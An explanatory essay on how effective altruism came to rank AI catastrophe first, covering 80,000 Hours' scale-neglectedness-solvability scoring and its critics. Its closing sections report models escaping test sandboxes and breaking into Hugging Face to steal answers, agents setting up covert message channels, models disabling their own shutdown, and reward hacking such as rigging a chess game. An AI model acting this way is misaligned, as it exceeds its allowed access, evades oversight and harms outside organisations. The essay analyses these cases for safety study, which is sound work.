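# Effective altruism's case for putting AI catastrophe first, and its critics

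## What effective altruism is and how AI became its first priority

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that tries to find the uses of money and work that do the most good. It developed in the late 2000s around philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in New York, and for years the public knew it mainly for sending money to malaria charities. Its career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. People disagree about how the movement arrived at that ranking, and understanding the disagreement requires a few ideas.

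### The ideas

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded several of the movement's organisations, described the basic idea in an interview with Yascha Mounk as looking at the world's big problems, asking how one person's time or money could do the most good, and then doing it. The formal definition he uses is deliberately minimal and names no specific cause, such as malaria or AI. As Gleiberman (2023) explains in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, it prescribes no particular action. It requires only that people prefer more good to less, rely on evidence and careful reasoning, and give everyone's wellbeing equal weight.

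Much of the reasoning relies on consequentialism, the moral theory that right acts are those with the best outcomes. Suppose someone has $3,000 and could either mend the roof of a local theatre they love or pay for medicine that saves a child's life abroad. A consequentialist asks which result is better, and loyalty to the theatre counts only through its effects. Utilitarianism is the version that judges outcomes only by wellbeing. In her hostile account, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) grants that the movement's long-term thinkers say they are uncertain which moral theory is correct, but finds that they still lean towards utilitarianism.

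Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems by how much good an extra person or dollar would do. Health is the standard starting example. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, health services and government agencies in Britain and the United States will spend over $1 million to save a life, while the best charities in poor countries can save a child's life for about $3,000. If that is right, a donor who cares equally about both lives should send the money abroad. 80,000 Hours uses three factors, scale, neglectedness and solvability, to extend the comparison to problems as different as malaria and AI risk.

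Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should be one of the main moral priorities today. 80,000 Hours illustrates the view with broken glass left in a forest. Leaving the glass there is wrong if a child cuts a foot on it, and it seems no less wrong if that happens a hundred years later.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of humanity's future potential, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the war that kills everyone is about 1% worse. It is far worse if future generations also count.

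### From the drowning child to the 2025 decision

Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, made the movement's best-known argument decades before the movement had a name. In "Famine, Affluence and Morality" (1972), prompted partly by famine in Bangladesh, Singer described a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks a passer-by must wade in to save the child, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who could save a stranger overseas by giving up a luxury have the same duty.

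According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out that a charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, and that an academic who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledged at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best fight poverty in developing countries. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had left finance and set up GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities worked.

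MacAskill and another Oxford student, Benjamin Todd, then founded 80,000 Hours in February 2011. Its best-known early advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job, in banking for instance, and donating much of the salary. Later that year the two Oxford groups needed a shared legal entity to hire staff. Seventeen people voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders had not meant the name for the public, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement.

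The movement's main funder grew out of a partnership formed in 2011 between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell had built its reputation on recommending only proven programmes. Its new project with the couple, GiveWell Labs, looked for unproven ones that might fail but would do an exceptional amount of good if they succeeded. That change matters here because nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing human extinction. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. It researches causes, chooses which organisations get grants, and funds them largely from the couple's fortune. 80,000 Hours also draws on its research when ranking problems.

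In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours put AI risk at the top of its list. 80,000 Hours explains the timing by two developments that year: an artificial neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. It reasoned that creating systems smarter than people would be one of the biggest events in history, comparable to the arrival of a new intelligent species.

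The rest of the movement shifted more slowly. Of the members surveyed in 2019, 22% said they had switched from another cause to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. In 2022, the year MacAskill published the bestseller *What We Owe the Future*, about 34% of EA funding went to those areas.

The movement's worst crisis came in November of that year, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had become one of the movement's largest donors. MacAskill had suggested earning to give to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill and other Oxford longtermists also advised FTX's charitable Future Fund, which, by Crary's account, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another group that MacAskill advised. A jury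 convicted Bankman-Fried of seven fraud charges in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt puts the theft from customers and investors at $10 billion.

The leading EA organisations had been playing down earning to give since about 2015 because, with billionaires donating, money seemed plentiful and skilled people scarce. By the time FTX collapsed, the advice that had started Bankman-Fried on his career was no longer the movement's main message, though its organisations had come to rely on his money.

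On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced on the movement's online forum, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, and saw a brief chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes the practical changes. Old articles on other causes would stay online, and the job board would still list other work, but more selectively. Staff would do little or no new research into careers outside AI, and less to build the EA community. The organisation conceded that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and called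 the decision a bet that might fail.

A few months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and removed "building effective altruism", which had counted as a pressing problem in its own right.

80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI first on its current list, meaning AI systems that gather resources and influence to pursue goals that conflict with ours, until people can no longer correct or stop them. AI-enabled power grabs by people come next, then catastrophic pandemics. A group of less developed concerns follows, most of them about AI, including the moral status of digital minds and the chance that competition pushes humanity to hand over control gradually. War between great powers, factory farming and wild animal suffering come after these. The movement's public work began with cheaply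 preventable diseases, which kill around 10 million people a year in poorer countries and rank near the bottom of the list, just above climate change. 80,000 Hours says it considers even these far more pressing than what most people work on, and that it is fairly sure the exact order is wrong somewhere.

### Was AI there from the start?

80,000 Hours describes this history as a repeated search that found bigger problems each time. Its founders learned about global poverty in 2009. They then asked whether anything caused more suffering and found factory farming, asked again and found future generations, and finally asked which threats to those generations were largest and most neglected. MacAskill has described a similar change of mind. In a 2022 article that Gleiberman quotes, he wrote that the thought of improving the lives of unknown future people "initially left me cold".

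"Longtermism comes before not after EA," Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. On this account the ideas come from transhumanism, the belief that technology will let people escape ageing, disease and the other limits of the human body. Transhumanists were already discussing superintelligent machines on email lists in the 1990s. One of them, Nick Bostrom, became an Oxford philosopher and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study the risks of advanced AI, among other things. Another, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. In a speech at the Oxford Union, Crary (2026) also traced longtermism to the Silicon Valley of the 1990s.

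This claim is only about where ideas came from. In the talk on philosophers and big AI, Crary concedes that EA itself "wasn't AI-oriented", and in 2023 she gave the usual account, in which EA focused first on poverty and farmed animals and longtermism grew out of that work. Weiss-Blatt goes further and accuses the founders of planning from the start to mislead donors and recruits, using poverty to attract them.

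Weiss-Blatt relies heavily on Gleiberman, who spent four years studying members' online writing and analysed 4,836 texts, most of them from between 2006 and 2022. Gleiberman distinguishes a "public-facing" EA, which talked about poverty, from a "core" EA, which talked about AI and existential risk on its own forums. There is strong evidence that the founders cared about existential risk early. Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to the subject the day they met in 2003. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped to make its first logo. In 2012 MacAskill wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, that anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously will find poverty relief "dwarfed" by it. This fits poorly with his remark in his 2022 book that he was writing the case that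 would have convinced him a decade earlier. However, the 2012 sentence is conditional, and people often see the strength of an argument years before they act on it.

There is also good evidence that some members wanted to keep AI out of the movement's public messaging. In 2011 a pseudonymous but influential figure in Giving What We Can told a school student that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours was right to "talk about 'lives saved' with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of EA mattered only so far as they drew people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who supports work on AI risk, said in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it" in public. One member who had worked as a community organiser recalled in 2020 feeling that an 80,000 Hours career coach had a hidden agenda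 to steer him towards AI. By 2019 people in the movement were circulating a guide on how to avoid the impression of a bait and switch, which recommended mentioning a wide range of causes early on.

This evidence does not show that the work on poverty was a sham. The first Giving What We Can pledge committed its members only to fighting poverty, and GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014. In the movement's first survey that year, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future. The three charities that received the most from respondents were all GiveWell recommendations for work in poor countries (MIRI came fourth). A movement using poverty work as a front would not usually send most of its money there. Yudkowsky, who made the most damaging remarks, was speaking as the founder of an AI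 organisation and did not run the Oxford groups. Gleiberman, who collected much of this material, does not doubt that longtermists sincerely believe they are helping others in the best way available.

The truth probably lies between the two versions. Several founders took existential risk seriously from the beginning, and some of their associates deliberately emphasised poverty because it was easier to explain. But the movement also raised a great deal of money for the poor from people who sincerely wanted to help them. The shift from poverty to animals to AI describes 80,000 Hours' public recommendations better than what its founders were reading. The 2025 decision to focus explicitly on AI has at least narrowed that gap. Binksmith, answering questions about the decision for 80,000 Hours, hoped it would make the organisation's views about what is most pressing more transparent.

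### Who belongs, and who is outside

The movement is small. A 2019 estimate put it at between 4,700 and 10,000 people, about 2,300 of them highly engaged. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members placed themselves on the left, 68.8% were male and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.4, and most were highly educated.

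Many effective altruists do not work on AI, though US officials who attack the movement tend to treat it and fear of AI as the same thing. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill lists the movement's main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work such as building the movement. AI safety has become a separate field with its own institutions, and MacAskill reports that student groups devoted to it are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people in AI safety now regard EA as a legacy movement that will fade away. MacAskill disagrees, and wants EA to take on neglected questions about life after AGI while continuing its work on poverty and animals.

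It is more useful to sort the movement's critics into insiders and outsiders by how they argue than by their biographies. An insider argues as a member trying to correct a project he or she shares. Singer is an insider. He doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment in history and wants EA to return to present suffering, but he has championed the movement since its early days and accepts its way of reasoning. Crary and Émile Torres are outsiders because they reject the project itself, although Torres, whom Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduces as a prominent public critic, used to be a longtermist. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who argues that longtermists overestimate existential risk, is much closer to the movement's academic side. He appeared on Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential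 risk* as a senior research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, which Gleiberman counts among the movement's key organisations. He also counts as an outsider, because he argues as an independent philosopher against the case for putting existential risk first.

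## How 80,000 Hours compares one problem with another

Comparing malaria, which kills people every day, with an AI catastrophe that may never happen requires a common measure. 80,000 Hours sets one out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Coefficient Giving created the first version of the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

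### The formula

The good that one extra person or dollar would do is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours breaks it into three factors. Scale is the good done for each share of the problem solved. Solvability is the share solved for each proportional increase in effort. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one extra person brings, which is large when few people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three gives:

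(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

"Share solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel.

Suppose the world loses a million years of healthy life to a disease each year, and 100 people work on the problem. One more person raises the effort by 1%. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem, a 1% increase solves roughly 0.1% of it, and the extra person saves about 1,000 healthy years annually.

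The raw numbers for different problems vary so widely that they are awkward to work with. When 80,000 Hours wrote the page, the world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. The organisation therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so a problem's total is the sum of its three scores.

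| Points | Scale: extinction risk removed by solving the problem | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less |
| 10 | 0.01% | | 10 | $1 million |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100% | 100 | $10 million |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 10% | 1,000 | $100 million |
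| 4 | 0.00001% | 1% | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 0.01% | 1 million | $100 billion |

80,000 Hours also measures scale in other ways. On its health measure, 8 points means a million years of healthy life saved each year. The disease above scores 8 for scale, 6 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, a total of 22. The organization converts a total of 20 into 100 healthy years per extra worker and a total of 24 into 10,000, so 22 corresponds to 1,000, the same answer as before.

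### A worked score for AI

80,000 Hours does not publish a current score for AI, so the inputs here are illustrative. If solving the problem would remove a 10% risk of existential catastrophe (estimates of the real figure vary enormously), it scores 16 for scale. If doubling the effort would remove 1% of that risk, it scores 4 for solvability. If 300 people work on it, it scores 7 for neglectedness, about halfway between the scores for 100 and 1,000 people.

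The total is 27. One extra person increases the effort by 1/300 and so removes 1/300 of 1% of the 10% risk, which is about 0.00033 percentage points, or three chances in a million. That reduction is small, but it lowers the chance of losing everything. If 3,000 people were already working on the problem, neglectedness would score 5, the total would be 25, and an extra person would reduce the risk by a tenth as much.

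80,000 Hours' table for scoring neglectedness has one column for staff and another for money, and the two scores can differ. 80,000 Hours tells readers to use the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. Its own example mistakenly scores $10 billion a year as 4, where the table has 2. For AI, the choice of column once made little difference. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the organisation's 2022 profile of the problem, estimated that around 300 people were working on it and that around $50 million was spent on it in 2020. Those figures score 7 for staff and 6.6 for money.

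### Is AI risk still neglected?

Both numbers have since grown a lot. *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours' current profile of power-seeking AI, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people, roughly 600 of them in technical research. That count covered only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours now guesses that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on loss of control. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

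Funding for AI safety has grown faster than staff. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. The funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice, as when one funder gives through another, and because the OpenAI Foundation's share also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

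At $1.8 billion, the money column gives a score of about 3.5. Under 80,000 Hours' rule, this replaces the score of 5 for 3,000 staff, and the illustrative total falls to 23.5. An extra worker then does about a sixtieth as much good as in the version with 300 people. This probably exaggerates the decline, because the table treats one worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year, and AI researchers and their computers cost far more than that. But even the staff column shows a roughly tenfold drop since 2022.

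In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, a lead of more than six points, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The growth in spending since 2017 would by itself remove about 4.6 of those points. In its current career guide, 80,000 Hours puts AI's advantage over the best work in global health at plausibly 100 times, or four points. AI can keep a lead that large only if its scale or solvability has risen. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons to think both have. It expects powerful systems sooner than it used to, and it can now point to many concrete research projects where there were once few.

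The funding figures leave out much of what governments and companies do. Since a revision described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours has counted only resources that people deliberately devote to a problem. These include a government institute that tests models for dangerous behaviour and a safety team inside an AI company, but not the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on making AI more capable.

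Some of that commercial work nevertheless makes AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, appears on 80,000 Hours' list of safety techniques. Companies also have a business reason to use it, since customers want a product that does what they ask. The framework accounts for such indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the deliberate effort achieves less if companies would have solved much of the problem anyway. In 80,000 Hours' example, few people work directly on preventing ageing, and most progress probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. This approach sensibly avoids double counting, but it means that a low headcount proves little on its own, because it leaves out what the companies do.

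In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, he argues, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), his modelling mostly supports spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what the funders in the bulletin expect to give.

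AI risk is much less neglected than it was, but it may still get far too little money. Both can be true because 80,000 Hours' score measures how crowded a field is, while Jones measures how far spending falls short of what the stakes justify. AI risk is still less crowded than most large problems. 80,000 Hours' career guide puts annual government and grant spending at about $1 billion for AI alignment and control, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change, all to the nearest factor of ten.

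The gap could close quickly, though. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new philanthropic money may become available for all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, spending would roughly triple from its 2026 level. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to account for future effort on a problem, which is a weakness when it advises people on forty-year careers.

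### Objections to the scoring

Some outside critics object to measurement itself because they say it hides injustice. The framework has difficulties even for people who accept measurement.

Narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually good part of global health to work on, and 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could exploit this. Narrowing does not raise a score by itself. If someone splits a problem with 3,000 workers into ten equal parts, each part gains two points on neglectedness for having a tenth of the workers and loses two on scale for having a tenth of the stakes. The score becomes misleading when scale and neglectedness are measured for different problems. For example, dividing the whole danger from AI, including dictators and engineered viruses, among the thousand or so people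 who work on alignment and control would make each worker look far more valuable than he or she is. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to assess scale and neglectedness as a pair.

It is harder to compare problems measured in different units. Comparing AI with malaria, for example, requires deciding how many years of healthy life a given cut in extinction risk is worth. 80,000 Hours treats a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life annually, and also to $3 trillion a year in extra income for the world's poorest two billion people. It calls these equivalences judgement calls and says its reasoning is hard to make explicit.

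A reader who valued the cut in extinction risk at a hundredth of what 80,000 Hours does would take four points off AI's score. 80,000 Hours begins to feel reasonably confident that one problem beats another when the gap is four points, so a single disagreement about value can erase a lead it would regard as fairly safe. It replies that anyone with different values can use a different measure of scale. That is fair, but it means the ranking is advice for people who share 80,000 Hours' values, and no amount of further research on AI would settle the matter for those who do not.

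Some members of the movement think neglectedness gets too much weight. Giving it the same weight as the other factors makes sense if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. If ten times as many people are working on a problem, the next person then contributes a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours believes that most problems work roughly like this because people take the best opportunities first.

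Some problems do not have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the movement's forum, gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden. Each extra worker carts away about as much as the last, so it hardly matters how many are already there. A commenter on the essay describes the opposite case. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could supply billions of people.

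AI safety could fit either pattern. 80,000 Hours hopes to reduce the risk by combining many partial safeguards, and diminishing returns are plausible there. If safety instead requires one difficult discovery, work on it produces no benefit until the discovery is complete, and the thousandth researcher may matter as much as the tenth. The essay's author gives a good answer in the comments, which is that nobody knows how hard the discovery is. If it is equally likely to need a thousand, ten thousand or a hundred thousand years of work, every tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success, so returns are still logarithmic. This answer gets weaker as researchers learn how much work the discovery needs.

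A field may also be empty because others have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good guide only when people ignore a problem for bad reasons. It thinks most people neglect future generations because they care too little about them, so anyone who cares more will find good opportunities left over. This argument will not persuade a sceptic about longtermism.

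### How solvable is it?

80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score. For malaria, past programmes show roughly what more money would achieve. No such evidence exists for preventing an AI takeover, so the score has to come from judgement, ideally that of many experts. In 2022 the organisation called the problem "moderately tractable" but stressed that it was uncertain. Its current profile cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which most respondents thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Some people in the field think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops.

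The forum essay tries to limit the guesswork. If a problem has a 10% chance of being solved when effort doubles, a problem ten times easier would be certain to be solved at the next doubling, and problems that easy are rare. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the effort, to reach the same 10%. The author thinks humanity could do better than that on most things that are possible, including a colony on Mars. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling. If so, the 1% in the worked example is at the pessimistic end, and AI's score might deserve to be several points higher.

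But the essay makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and problems nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation. One commenter points out that MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, sees no promising way to tackle the core of AI risk. Another cites a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, that almost all the projects he looks into there are as likely to do harm as good. That is a serious difficulty for the scoring, because even the lowest score on the logarithmic solvability scale stands for a small improvement, so the scale can't represent work that makes things worse.

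When a problem's score is uncertain, averaging the possible scores underrates long shots. Suppose doubling the effort on a problem is equally likely to solve 10% of it (6 points) or 0.01% of it (0 points). Averaging the points gives 3, which corresponds to about 0.3%. Averaging the percentages gives the correct expected value of about 5%, which is sixteen times as much.

A different mistake can overstate the case for working on AI. Multiplying three separate best guesses is safe only if they do not depend on each other, and for AI they very likely do, because the worlds in which AI is most dangerous may be the ones in which safety research helps least. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the risk is 19% and doubling the effort removes 0.1% of it. In the second, the risk is 1% and doubling the effort removes 1.9% of it. The average risk is 10% and the average solvability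 is 1%, as in the worked example. But if we work out the benefit in each situation and then average the two, we get only about a fifth of the example's figure.

### What the ranking rests on now

80,000 Hours tells readers to take the total scores with "a lot of salt". Its scores have implied that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it does not believe the differences are that large, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on an unfashionable problem may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. It also warns that the page and the measures used there do not fully reflect its current thinking, though it stands by the general approach.

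80,000 Hours has stopped giving numerical estimates for the problems on its list. Arden Koehler, answering questions as its website director in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, said the estimates had not really been driving the staff's views and had seemed more precise than they were. Under the process Koehler described, one person starts from the previous list, surveys staff and outside advisers, discusses the results with colleagues and decides. Koehler had that role at the time and acknowledged having an outsized influence. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. Koehler wrote that the three factors still shape the organisation's views substantially, but that no formula combines the opinions.

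80,000 Hours was reasonable to drop false precision, but this made its ranking harder to check. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k priorities list*, a reader compared the verbal ratings 80,000 Hours gave nuclear security and factory farming. Both were rated "large" in scale, and factory farming was rated more neglected and at least as tractable, yet nuclear security ranked higher. The reader guessed that an unstated judgement about long-term value explained the order. The framework page supports that guess. 80,000 Hours writes there that, in practice, assessing scale comes down to which issues matter most for future generations.

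## The argument that people could lose control of advanced AI

80,000 Hours puts AI at the top of its list mainly because it thinks people could lose control of it. In its current profile of the problem, *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours makes four claims about the danger:

1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may seek power and aim to take it away from humanity.
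3. They could succeed, and that would be an existential catastrophe.
4. People may build them without enough safeguards, despite the risk.

A fifth claim, that the problem is neglected and solvable, affects how it ranks against other causes. Much of the reasoning comes from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. The argument that people could lose control needs all of the first four claims. If advanced systems never seek power, for example, it hardly matters how good they would be at seizing it.

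### The escapes of 2026

The older literature relies heavily on thought experiments and very simple programs. In 2026 there were real cases, in which models got out of the computing environments that companies had built to contain them. The testers' instructions to the models matter a good deal in these cases.

In one case, Anthropic put Mythos Preview, a model it was still developing, in a "sandbox", an environment with tightly restricted internet access. The model was instructed to get around the restrictions and email Sam Bowman, an AI safety researcher. It exploited security loopholes and sent the email, but it also posted details of its success on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

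A few months later, in July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes one such test, ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to turn a real, reported flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nobody told the models to leave the sandbox, but by Willison's account they broke out to steal the answers.

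According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs of trouble came in May, when AI agents used an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to send one another messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a message board emerged, was lost in a wipe and came back. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. Agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in it to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, with the help of login credentials that other organisations had left exposed. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems.

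OpenAI's models escaped during tests about hacking and broke into Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control, though it did little immediate damage. It was a less severe loss of control than the kind in 80,000 Hours' argument, since OpenAI could still stop the models. OpenAI calls the break-in a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. But the case is better evidence than the sandwich email, because nobody instructed the models to escape. 80,000 Hours also mentions that Anthropic's models breached outside companies' systems during testing.

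### Will people build AI with long-term goals?

80,000 Hours counts a system as having a goal if it behaves as though it has one, meaning that it represents an outcome, plans how to reach it and adapts when something gets in the way. In this sense, a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, whether or not it really wants to get there.

80,000 Hours worries about systems that would have long-term goals, situational awareness (a good understanding of the world and of their own place in it), and abilities far beyond those of today's systems. Companies have commercial reasons to build such systems. A program that can do several weeks of a software engineer's work is worth far more than one that can do ten minutes of it, and several weeks of work requires making long plans and revising them. Coding agents already plan a project, write the code, run tests and fix what fails, and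 the length of the tasks they can complete has been growing for years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead predict, in "AI as Normal Technology", that future AI systems will be useful tools under human control and will not pursue goals autonomously. 80,000 Hours replies that keeping a person involved may eventually make the results worse. AI already does better alone than with a human partner at chess, and in some cases at medical diagnosis. A company that insists on human involvement could then lose out to one that doesn't.

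This is a good reason to expect companies to give AI systems long tasks, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to have dangerous long-term goals. An AI system might spend a month preparing a company's accounts, but its task ends when the accounts are finished. The next claim depends on the system having goals that have no end point and that drive its behaviour whatever the latest prompt is. 80,000 Hours moves rather quickly from long tasks to goals of this kind. Its best support for this step is the example of an AI chief executive, whose owners would want it to improve the company's performance over months or years. That goal has no natural end, and it is easy to see why someone would pay for a system that could pursue it.

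Crary rejects the claim at an earlier step, because she sees no clear reason to expect language models to become agents. In her April 2026 talk on philosophers and big AI, she describes agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She thinks any belief that human-level AI is imminent because agency will somehow emerge from language models is "more religious than scientific".

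Later events count against this as a prediction about behaviour. Three months after the talk, language models working as agents communicated with one another, found an unknown security flaw and broke into a company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of a test score. Crary could reply that she has a richer idea of agency in mind, and that none of this shows a model considering whether it *should* break in. That may be true, but the risk argument doesn't need the richer idea. A system that overcomes obstacles to reach an objective is more worrying if it never considers whether it should.

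Crary was most directly criticizing the idea that models will improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to conduct AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a report out on the acceleration of AI research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, counted among the week's three big stories. AI that helps people do research is far from explosive growth, but it is a firmer basis for expecting such growth than faith that agency will somehow emerge.

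### Would such systems seek power?

Developers train an AI model on vast amounts of text, rewarding some outputs and discouraging others. They do not write its goals directly, so they learn how it behaves only after training it. 80,000 Hours describes two ways this can go wrong.

In specification gaming, a developer asks for or rewards something other than what they wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes in a garden. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. More recently, researchers asked reasoning models to win at chess, and some of them hacked the game to declare an instant checkmate.

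In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though the developer rewards the right thing, because the wrong goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour during training. One AI learned to play a simple racing game in which a coin always lay along the route. When researchers moved the coin, the AI left the route to fetch it and sometimes lost the race.

A wrong goal may be harmless in itself but still make an AI system dangerous by giving it instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve something else. A driver who wants to reach another city needs fuel, whatever the reason for the trip. Similarly, a system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid being switched off, to prevent people from changing its goal, and to acquire money, computing power or influence. If its developers never intended that goal, the system may also expect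 them to try to correct it. 80,000 Hours argues that such a system's safest course could be to disempower people before they can do so.

There is some evidence for the milder parts of this argument. In controlled tests, some models have disabled their own shutdown mechanism, unprompted, so that they could finish a task. METR found in May 2026 that models cheat more often as test tasks get harder. But 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why such tests may exaggerate the danger. A model may recognise a test and act as it thinks the testers expect, a badly built scenario may leave it with no good option, and the bad behaviour often drops sharply when the testers remove leading instructions.

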